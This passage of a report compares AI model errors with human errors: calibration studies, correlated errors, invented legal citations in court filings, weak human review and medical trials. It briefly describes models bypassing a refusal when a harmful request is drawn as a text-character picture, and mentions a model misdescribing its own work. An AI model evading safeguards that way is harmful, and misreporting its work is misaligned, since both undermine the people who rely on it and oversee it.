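Evidence from inside a model could eventually be an exception. If researchers showed that a sound mechanism controls a model's answers across the situations it would face, that might support trusting the model where testing is impossible, as with missile launches. Tracing one diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a set of sums in Llama falls far short of showing this.

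## How model error compares with human error

The argument against giving models the final say assumes that their errors differ from human errors in ways that matter. This is easier to believe when models are compared with an ideal expert, who knows the limits of their own knowledge and always decides the same case the same way, than when they are compared with real people, who are less reliable. Few experiments have given people and models the same tasks, and most used older models than people now consult, but the results rule out some claimed differences and support others.

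### Confidence on the same questions

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with between 106 and 502 people each. The people predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified rough sketches, and answered two sets of trivia questions. ChatGPT and Gemini (or its predecessor, Bard) did the same tasks, and two Claude models also answered the trivia questions. Both the people and the models estimated how many answers they would get right, or had got right, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the true score.

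The models' estimates were more accurate than the people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as accurate in four, and less accurate in seven. Claude models produced eight of the 13 more accurate results, so the outcome depends heavily on the choice of model. Both people and models were usually overconfident.

For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) organised a trivia tournament between 17 human teams and three models, in which the people did better. A moderator read out clues that got steadily easier, and a team could interrupt at any point to answer but lost points if it was wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than the human teams did. Most of the people knew less than the best models for most of each question, but they were better at judging when they knew enough to answer.

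Some of this gap comes from the design. The question writers revised their clues so that an older model, GPT-3.5, kept guessing wrong until almost the end, and the researchers had used easier questions to set the confidence at which each model would interrupt. The players were also experienced in this skill, whereas Cash and colleagues recruited ordinary people online. The two studies suggest that a model can judge its own chances of being right better than an average person but worse than a practised one. A hospital would need to compare the model with its doctors, whom neither study tested.

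People are typically overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have known since the 1970s. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 models, though it tested no people. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. In one set, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. They reported 34% confidence that their guess was within one year, when the chance was 10%, and 81% confidence that it was within 20 years, when the chance was 92%.

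If confidence varies less than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so this pattern can be explained without any special psychology. The five models that reason at length before answering adjusted their confidence much better. On the lifespan questions, their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that older models adjusted their confidence to question difficulty less than people do. The human figures came from a 2008 study with different questions, so the comparison is loose. In one test, on 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o was right 31% of the time but reported 87% confidence. When the researchers showed it questions in batches and asked only how many it could answer, its estimate fell to 25%, and it then got 36% right.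 Asking for the estimate separately from the answers removed most of the overconfidence.

People also give ranges that are too narrow. Mandelkern and a co-author report in *The case for overconfidence is overstated* that ranges people call 90% certain usually contain the true value only 40–60% of the time. They add that people may narrow their ranges on purpose to be informative, since saying that the UK's population is between 1 million and 1 billion is certainly right but not very useful. The models that Hobor and colleagues tested gave 95% ranges that contained the true value 9–44% of the time. The best of them came close to the human figures and the worst fell far short, though here too the people and the models answered different questions.

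Overconfidence is therefore a difference of degree, and it doesn't always favour people.

### Noticing how it went

People who have just struggled through a test usually have some idea that it went badly. Cash and colleagues tested for this awareness by asking for score estimates before and after a task, without revealing the scores. The table shows average results for the sketches and for the second set of trivia, which asked about life at an unnamed university.

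| Task | Who | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 30 trivia questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| 30 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| 30 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
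| 30 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini recognised about one sketch in 20 and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Haiku's estimates, however, improved in both studies that included it, so Carnegie Mellon's news report on the study, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, goes too far in stating that only the humans appeared able to adjust. Experience didn't always help people either. In the other trivia study, they lowered their average estimate from 11.2 to 9.7 out of 22, although they had got 11.5 right and random guessing would have averaged 11.

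Confidence can also be judged by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On the sketches, people scored 79% and ChatGPT 76%. On the trivia, people scored 50–52% and the models 48–65%. The low human scores probably reflect the questions more than the people, who were mostly guessing and had little knowledge to base their confidence on.

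Even a good score may not show that a model's confidence reflects its own limits, because the score could come from recognising questions that are hard for everyone. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether differences in confidence between 20 leading models matched differences in their performance. Once the questions on which all the models agreed were removed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed. If that is right, users can infer from a model's stated uncertainty that a question looks difficult, but can infer little about whether that particular model can answer it.

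However, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work in which GPT-5 could report on its own decision processes about as well as people can, though GPT-4o could not. An earlier review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), attributes such conflicting findings partly to the many ways researchers measure confidence. So some older models were worse than people at noticing when they had performed poorly, but nobody has shown that this is true of language models in general.

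### Scattered or clustered errors

Schneier and Sanders's claim that human errors cluster while model errors are scattered has spread widely. An article from the United Nations University repeats that AI mistakes "appear randomly across all subjects", but offers no measurements.

Existing measurements show that language models' errors cluster on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. Some of these shared errors came from mistakes in the answer key. But if errors fell at random, even models that each got 60% of the questions wrong would all miss the same one only about once in 160 million questions.

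Many of the clusters also involve identifiable kinds of question. Models do badly on facts that appear rarely in their training text and on questions with a false premise. In the trivia tournament, they did well when a clue named something closely tied to the answer, such as a protein or a neighbourhood, but badly when it only described that thing, as in a question that described Maurice Ravel's music without giving titles. Hobor and colleagues found that models guess low on health statistics. The models' estimates beat a fixed guess of 50% in 97.5% of cases when the true percentage was under 20, but in only 58% when it was over 50.

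Whether people and models make mistakes on the same questions depends on the subject. Cash and colleagues compared how difficult each item was for people and for models. On the sketches, the correlation between people and ChatGPT was 0.87, so they found nearly the same drawings hard. On the university trivia, it was 0.50 to 0.71, depending on the model. On the general trivia, it was 0.05 to 0.21, too low to distinguish from zero. These figures are rough because each study had only 20 to 30 items, but they suggest that a reviewer's sense of which cases are hard will help predict a model's mistakes in some subjects and not in others.

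Some model errors were also further from the right answer than any the human players made. One question asked for a philosophical treatise, Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, and models in the tournament answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". Other errors were ones a tired person could make. When a question about Alice Walker mentioned her trip to write about Zora Neale Hurston, GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston".

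The claim that model errors are scattered is therefore unproven, and the evidence is mostly against it. But in some subjects models do have different weak spots from people, so an institution has to find them by testing the model, since its experience with staff may not reveal them.

### Rewording and disagreement

Critics often complain that a model's answer changes when someone rephrases the question. Hobor and colleagues cite work in which changing the numbers or symbols in a maths problem, but not the method, reduced models' accuracy by 10–20%. When Xu, Wen and colleagues added an irrelevant instruction to answer as an expert, models' confidence went up but their accuracy hardly changed. A company that begins its medical product's instructions with "You are an experienced physician" might make the product sound more confident without making it more accurate.

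People are also sensitive to wording, and they handle some irrelevant details worse than models do. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that information about an argument's source biases people's judgments of logical fallacies more than it biases models'.

In courts and hospitals, the more serious inconsistency is between professionals. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was about seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by nearly four years on average. Defendants can't choose their judge, so much of the sentence depends on which judge they are assigned.

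A single model asked the same thing repeatedly varies less than a group of people does, at least on simple tasks. Cash and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o take a general trivia test 100 times. Its estimates of its own score had a standard deviation of about 0.7–0.9 questions, compared with 3.8 for 110 people, but they were consistently too high.

A fair comparison would give judges and models the same cases in several wordings and measure how much their decisions changed. Without such a study, the claim that models are less consistent than the people they would replace is unproven. An institution can also remove some of a model's inconsistency by fixing the wording of the questions it asks, but it can't make 208 judges reach the same decisions.

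One clear exception is that a model's answer can depend on the form of a request. The United Nations University article mentions that some models refused to explain how to build a dangerous device, but complied when the request appeared as a picture made of text characters. No person would change their mind for that reason. This difference from human error matters where someone has a motive to look for such tricks, as a fraudster or an enemy army would.

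### The same mistake in every case

Suppose 10,000 doctors each decide one case, each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated. About 100 patients will get a wrong decision, and the total will almost always be between 70 and 130.

Now suppose one model decides all 10,000 cases. The cases fall into 100 types, with 100 patients in each. For each type, there is a 1% chance that the model has learned a wrong rule, which it applies to every patient of that type. The expected number of errors is again 100, but the errors come in groups of 100, so the total could be zero or several hundred.

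| Number of wrong decisions | 10,000 doctors | One model |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost never | 37% |
| About 100 | almost always | 37% |
| 200 or more | almost never | 26% |

The model may well be perfect, but there is a 26% chance that it does at least double the expected harm and an 8% chance that it does at least triple the expected harm. The patients it harms also share a trait, such as a rare allergy. If one of them asks a second doctor, the chance that both doctors are wrong is 1 in 10,000, but a second opinion from the same model at another hospital will also be wrong.

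Concentrated errors are also easier to find. An inspector who rechecks one case of each of the 100 types will find every wrong rule the model has learned. The same number of checks on the doctors' decisions would find about one of their 100 errors. But checking by type works only if the inspector can list the types in advance, so it would miss a fault that affects a combination of conditions nobody foresaw.

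The example exaggerates the contrast between models and doctors. A real model's answers vary between attempts, and real doctors can share the same mistake. For decades, doctors around the world blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, when the usual cause was a bacterium.

Using models from several companies may not fully restore the variety, because different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set it was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they had different designs and came from different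 companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

Models often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when one model grades another. The grader overrates models less accurate than itself because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it makes the same mistake.

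Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms offer the same kind of job and each interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at all (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some agreement between models is justified, since weak applicants should rank low everywhere. Human recruiters also share opinions and prejudices. The paper cites a theoretical argument that identical rankings can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from and firms still fill about as many jobs. But if all the firms use the same model, an applicant it underrates is underrated at every firm.

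When one model replaces many people, its errors are more concentrated than theirs, and this is probably the most important difference for large-scale decisions. Between several models and several people, the difference is likely one of degree, but none of these studies measured how often different people get the same questions wrong. In the general trivia results from Cash and colleagues, a question's difficulty for one model usually predicted its difficulty for another (correlations of 0.41–0.82 for five of the six pairs), but not for people. This suggests that in a subject like that, a person who knows the material may catch errors that a second model would repeat.

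### Invented sources and false memories

A language model may invent a court case, with a name, a date and a page number, but honest people also confabulate. The clearest examples are patients with damaged memories, who fill the gaps with detailed stories that they believe.

Healthy people also make up explanations without realizing it. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most of the time people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

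Ordinary memory also produces plausible errors. In experiments published in 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". People recalled a closely related word that wasn't on the list, such as "sleep", about 40% of the time. A language model makes a similar error when it produces a title that fits the subject but belongs to no real article.

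Because of these similarities, some researchers want to replace the word "hallucination". In *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023), Andrew Smith, Felix Greaves and Trishan Panch preferred "confabulation", because it means a mistaken reconstruction from existing knowledge, with no intention to deceive. But a person who confabulates believes the story, and it is disputed whether models believe anything. The word also suggests an illness, while a model invents things as part of its normal operation.

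Model errors least resemble human errors in exact details. Most people can't recall the volume and page number of an article they have read, and know they can't, so they look it up or leave it out. A full reference from a colleague is therefore good evidence that they have seen the source. But a model can generate the page number as easily as the subject. In the orthodontics audit, Allaf and Ozcan couldn't find almost half of Llama 3.3's citations, a record that would suggest fraud if a clerk had produced it.

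People and models both invent information, but they differ in how often they do it and how much false detail they include. For formal references, the difference is probably large. Nobody seems to have measured it by asking professionals and models to write the same documents from memory.

### Who learns from a mistake

A surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient may face a lawsuit, an inquiry and years of remembering the mistake. Fear of these consequences makes people careful, and the experience usually changes how they work. A deployed language model has no such fear, and the weights that determine its answers don't change when a user points out an error. It may apologise and correct itself, but it can make the same mistake in the next conversation. Some products store notes for later use, and a hospital can add a rule to a model's instructions, but these measures help only where someone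 has set them up.

Changing a model requires its developer to retrain it or alter the product, and the change then reaches every user. If 1,000 hospitals use a model that confuses two drugs, one update can correct the error in all of them. If human staff made the same error, each hospital would have to retrain its own people, and do so again whenever someone new arrived. Until the update comes, all 1,000 hospitals are exposed to the model's error, including those that have already reported it.

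Updates can also make other things worse. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, gave more wrong answers to factual questions than Mythos 5. Michael and colleagues warn that training on human ratings may increase overconfidence. A doctor who learns not to confuse two drugs doesn't usually become more willing to guess about others, so a hospital can still rely on what it knows about that doctor. After a major update to a model, the hospital has to repeat at least some of its tests.

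Sanctions still have a role because courts and regulators can punish the developer or the hospital. But fear of punishment leads people to hide their mistakes, so aviation authorities often promise not to punish pilots who report their own errors. A model has no career to protect, but it can still misdescribe its own work, as the physics trials showed. A hospital that keeps complete records can examine every decision the model made without relying on the model's account.

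Whether this difference counts for or against a model depends on how people report and correct its errors. If hospitals report errors to the developer and the developer corrects them within days, a model's mistakes may be less likely to recur than those of 10,000 doctors. If nobody collects the reports, the model will keep making the same error for as long as people use it.

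## Whether people catch the errors

A common compromise is to let a model advise and a person decide. This prevents harm only if the person notices when the advice is wrong. Courts are a good place to study how often people notice, because opponents have a reason to attack each other's filings and judges publish the mistakes they find.

### Lawyers who didn't look

In 2023 lawyers at a New York firm used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their filing in *Mata v. Avianca* cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them. They submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written and which cited more invented cases. Judge Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had consciously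 avoided the truth and misled the court. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named on a fake decision.

Asking ChatGPT for the text of the decisions was a weak check, because a model that can invent a case can also invent its text. Only a source independent of the model, such as a law library, could have exposed the problem. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* describes a similar mistake by a Louisiana lawyer in 2026. A law clerk noticed fabricated quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that either weren't in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

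Independent sources can also pick up false material. Castel attached one of the fake decisions to the Avianca ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, loaded the fake decision's full text and linked to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within a few days.

### What the database counts

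Charlotin's database has grown quickly. It had 212 cases in July 2025, according to *AI Hallucination Cases* (Jones, 2025), a mailing-list post named after the database. The database itself listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 in late November. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

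An entry normally requires a court or tribunal to have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, but Charlotin makes an exception for some judges' decisions in which people alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it.

Researchers can't calculate an error rate from these figures without knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and how many hallucinations nobody noticed or no court wrote about. The total could rise because more people use AI, because lawyers check less, or because judges check more. The legal-writing columnist Bryan Garner also points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

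The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may reflect the time it takes to find cases. The legal-software company Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, so Charlotin had added 150 by the time of Robert's article. Only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

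Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports no spike in invalid citations. About 6% were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots.

That result suggests that invented cases are still a small share of all citations, and that human lawyers are careless too. It doesn't show that the inventions are harmless, because a reader can usually still find a real case when its page number is mistyped, but can't find a case that doesn't exist. Sobel and colleagues also found it very hard to tell hallucinations from human errors at this scale, so they could have missed a modest increase in hallucinations.

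### Judges who signed fabricated rulings

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false material. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, and that this put nonexistent quotations into the order. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft his opinion, which referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case.

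Both judges signed the rulings themselves, as The Washington Times (2025) notes. Neals had forbidden generative AI in his office and Wingate had no rules about it, but both issued rulings with errors, which litigants found. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that a lawyer in Neals's case wrote a letter listing misstated outcomes and fake quotations, and that the judge withdrew the opinion the day after the date on the letter.

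Wingate's case had further consequences in October 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled Wingate's injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. It also ordered a different judge to take over. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, adds that Wingate's orders had also cited a nonexistent case.

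Neals and Wingate met the conditions under which a minister can answer for someone else's decision, since they could have rejected the drafts, they had the case files, and they set their own pace. Those conditions make a proper review possible but don't ensure that anyone does one. The litigants had a strong interest in finding a mistake, which the judges lacked.

### Tools that search before they answer

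Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to remove the errors before lawyers see them. Their products retrieve real cases and statutes and give them to the model with the question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these products in spring 2024 on more than 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

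Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and accurate ones to 19%, so about half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

Many of these errors would be easy to miss in a quick check because the cited cases are real. Westlaw's tool described some rulings as the opposite of what the courts had decided. It also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. A lawyer would notice that mistake, but someone usually has to read the case to catch a misstated ruling. Westlaw's answers also contained more statements to check because they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+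 AI.

Those products are now more than two years old. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports a newer test of eight models, each of which was the free default in ChatGPT at some point up to late 2025. The researchers gave each model the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as fake if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

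About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and the cases were less famous, which makes them harder to verify. The test shows that a newer model isn't always safer for someone who has stopped checking. It doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that better models explain this year's fall, because it doesn't include any model from 2026.

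### How readers respond to confident text

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) directly tests how a model's wording affects people's willingness to rely on it. The study recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, half in English and half in the other language. With each question they saw the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up.

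When a reply opened by expressing strong certainty, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more likely to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge may be a weaker warning to them. Adding the same expressions of doubt in every language would therefore not protect all users equally.

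People relied even more on statements that expressed neither confidence nor doubt than on emphatic ones. That may be the most important result for everyday use, since models rarely express confidence or doubt unless asked.

Rathi and colleagues combined these figures with GPT-4o's error rates. On a set of exam questions, 11% of its strongly worded English answers were wrong. If people rely on 66% of such answers, about 7% will be both wrong and relied on. In Japanese the figure is about 12%. This calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. Participants couldn't tell them apart because they never saw the answers, so the study measures how people respond to tone. Real readers will reject some wrong answers because the content looks odd.

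In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a model's answers with explanations and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants tended to overestimate it. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers could use this remedy widely, but it can't help when the model's internal confidence in a false answer is high.

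Many products now also display the model's reasoning, or a summary of it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this encourages people to defer to the model for the wrong reasons. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem to think. People don't defer to everything that thinks, but if they also believe the system is cleverer than they are, deferring to it seems sensible. The displayed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, so they can be poor evidence that it is right.

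Lack and colleagues offer an argument without an experiment of their own. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the source. This suggests that few people check the summaries, but many of them probably had no need to. Steyvers's result on longer explanations gives the argument some support.

Their recommendation to discourage people from asking models for reasons goes too far. Reasons can give a reviewer something to check, as in Yang and Wang's engineering test, where the text of some replies revealed a flaw that the "solved" label hid. Their value depends on whether the reviewer tests them or is merely reassured by them.

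### Why checking lapses

Checking costs time, and the cost of finding each error rises as errors become rarer. Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes to check a citation, and that fake citations are spread at random through briefs of 20 citations each. The rates that Liu and colleagues measured would then have these effects:

| Share of citations that are fake | Checking time for each fake found | Chance that a brief contains no fakes |
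|---|---|---|
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | 40 minutes | 0.3% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 2.5 hours | 26% |
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 13.5 hours | 78% |

A lawyer who skipped the checks with the worst model would almost certainly file a fake case the first time, and would probably learn from it. With the best model, the lawyer has nearly even odds of filing three briefs in a row without one. After that, the lawyer would come to see checking as a waste of more than three hours per brief, even though a fake case does the client no less harm when it finally appears.

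Rare errors are also harder to see, even for someone who is looking. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who expects to find no errors in a brief is likely to have a similar problem, though reading a brief isn't the same as scanning a picture.

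Fluent text makes errors harder to catch because it lacks the vague passages and gaps that show a supervisor where a junior lawyer's research is weak. Legal citations follow a fixed format, so an invented case looks as neat as a real one. Charlotin told AFP that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to know that a citation is real is to check it.

Some checks would take as long as the work the model was supposed to save. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief appealing a client's murder conviction. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the lawyer had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief contained invented witnesses and police testimony, apparently including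 a description of the gunman's clothes.

A lawyer can't look up a witness in a database the way they can look up a case, so someone has to compare the summary with the trial record. A person who has read the whole record hardly needs the summary. The client, who is serving a life sentence, depended on the lawyer to make that comparison. A public defender now represents the client, and the appeal is still pending.

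### Where checking is cheap

Invented court cases are among the easiest hallucinations to catch, because a computer can check for them. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. A lookup like this won't miss an error through boredom, as a person might, and it doesn't rely on the model to establish that a case exists.

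Liu and colleagues tested whether language models with access to search tools could do more than this. They planted errors in passages from real appeal briefs, using briefs filed before 2022 so that AI was unlikely to have written them. They also added some false, model-written descriptions of rulings. GPT-5 found 82.8% of the errors overall. The table combines their results with figures from Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*.

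| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100% |
| Name and reference from different cases | 97.1% |
| Misstated ruling | 84.0% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

The system would have caught the fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca* before the lawyers filed them. It also found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. But it raised many false alarms. Only 47.6% of the passages it flagged contained a known error, even though the researchers had planted errors in half of the brief excerpts. Errors are rarer in ordinary filings, so an even larger share of its warnings there would probably be false. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the warnings.

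Many false alarms came from gaps in the free records. The test included 129 genuine citations that the free lookup couldn't find. GPT-5 flagged 24% of them as fake, and a weaker model, Qwen3.5, flagged 66%. Most official page numbers are available only through paid services, which explains the poor result for wrong pages. Better public records would improve the checks without any change to the models. They would most help people who represent themselves and can't afford a subscription.

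Checking whether a real case supports a lawyer's point is harder. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 language models on this task, and they noticed 93–100% of the time when the researchers replaced the correct case with a wrong one. This is encouraging, but a replacement case may concern a different subject, which would make the error easier to notice than a subtle misreading of the right case.

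A citation check won't reveal a bad argument built on real cases. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice these mistakes. Automated checks are still useful because they leave that lawyer more time to think about the argument.

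### When human review is a safeguard

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling good advice. Suppose a model is wrong in 30 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 18 of these errors but also overturns 2% of the 970 right answers, or about 19. Although the reviewer caught most of the model's errors, the final decisions contain about 31 errors, slightly more than the 30 there would have been without review. An institution therefore has to measure both how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

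An organization can test whether reviewers catch a model's errors by planting known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. The results show how many real errors the reviewers are likely to miss, which court records can't show. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, so their attention is less likely to fade. A hospital would have to remove any planted error before it could affect a patient.

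Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model. A doctor who reads only the model's summary of a patient's history can't tell that it omits an allergy. Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the model's may help, since a disagreement would prompt the doctor to look again. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, so an institution that wants this protection has to allow time for it.

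Courts have an advantage over most other institutions because the opposing side is motivated to find mistakes. Nobody has that role when a model recommends a treatment or refuses a benefit. At least when an error could cause serious harm, an institution could appoint a second reviewer whose employer rewards them for finding errors rather than for clearing cases quickly.

For some decisions, no arrangement of this kind will work. An officer who sees only the model's output and has 20 seconds to approve a target has no time to get independent evidence. The approval records who approved the target but does little to prevent a mistake. A law that requires human approval for the use of force should also require that the officer have enough time and independent evidence for a real chance of catching the model's errors.

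## Whether models decide better than the people they would replace

When reviewers miss a model's errors, patients and defendants bear the consequences, so it matters how those errors compare with the ones a person would have made. That comparison depends not only on accuracy but also on which person the model would replace, how harmful each one's errors are, and whether the model fails on cases the person would have handled safely. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

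### Doctors, models and the two together

In 2024 Goh and colleagues published a trial that compared physicians alone, physicians using GPT-4, and GPT-4 by itself. The 50 physicians, 24 of them still in specialist training, had an hour for up to six written cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used the model scored their reasoning. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

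Physicians with access to the model did much worse than the model did on its own. The trial did not test why. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The scoring also gave credit for things like listing the evidence against a diagnosis, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a patient would have been harmed.

A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how clinicians used the model. The clinician and a customised GPT system each made a diagnosis independently, and the system then generated a commentary on where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians did better this way than with their usual resources, whether they saw the system's diagnosis before or after making their own, but they still did not outperform the system alone. Their improvement suggests that the disappointing result in 2024 was partly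 due to how physicians used the tool.

Both trials used written cases, in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of real stroke patients. Twelve Chinese physicians chose between a clot-dissolving drug, removal of the clot, standard medical treatment and a finding that the patient had no such stroke. For some cases they also saw recommendations from DeepSeek-R1. An answer counted as correct if it matched the final decision of the hospital's specialist team.

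| Study | Cases | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | written | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | written | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Yan and colleagues | records of real patients | 73% | 89% | up to 85%, on earlier patients |

The first row gives median scores for reasoning, and the others give accuracy, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

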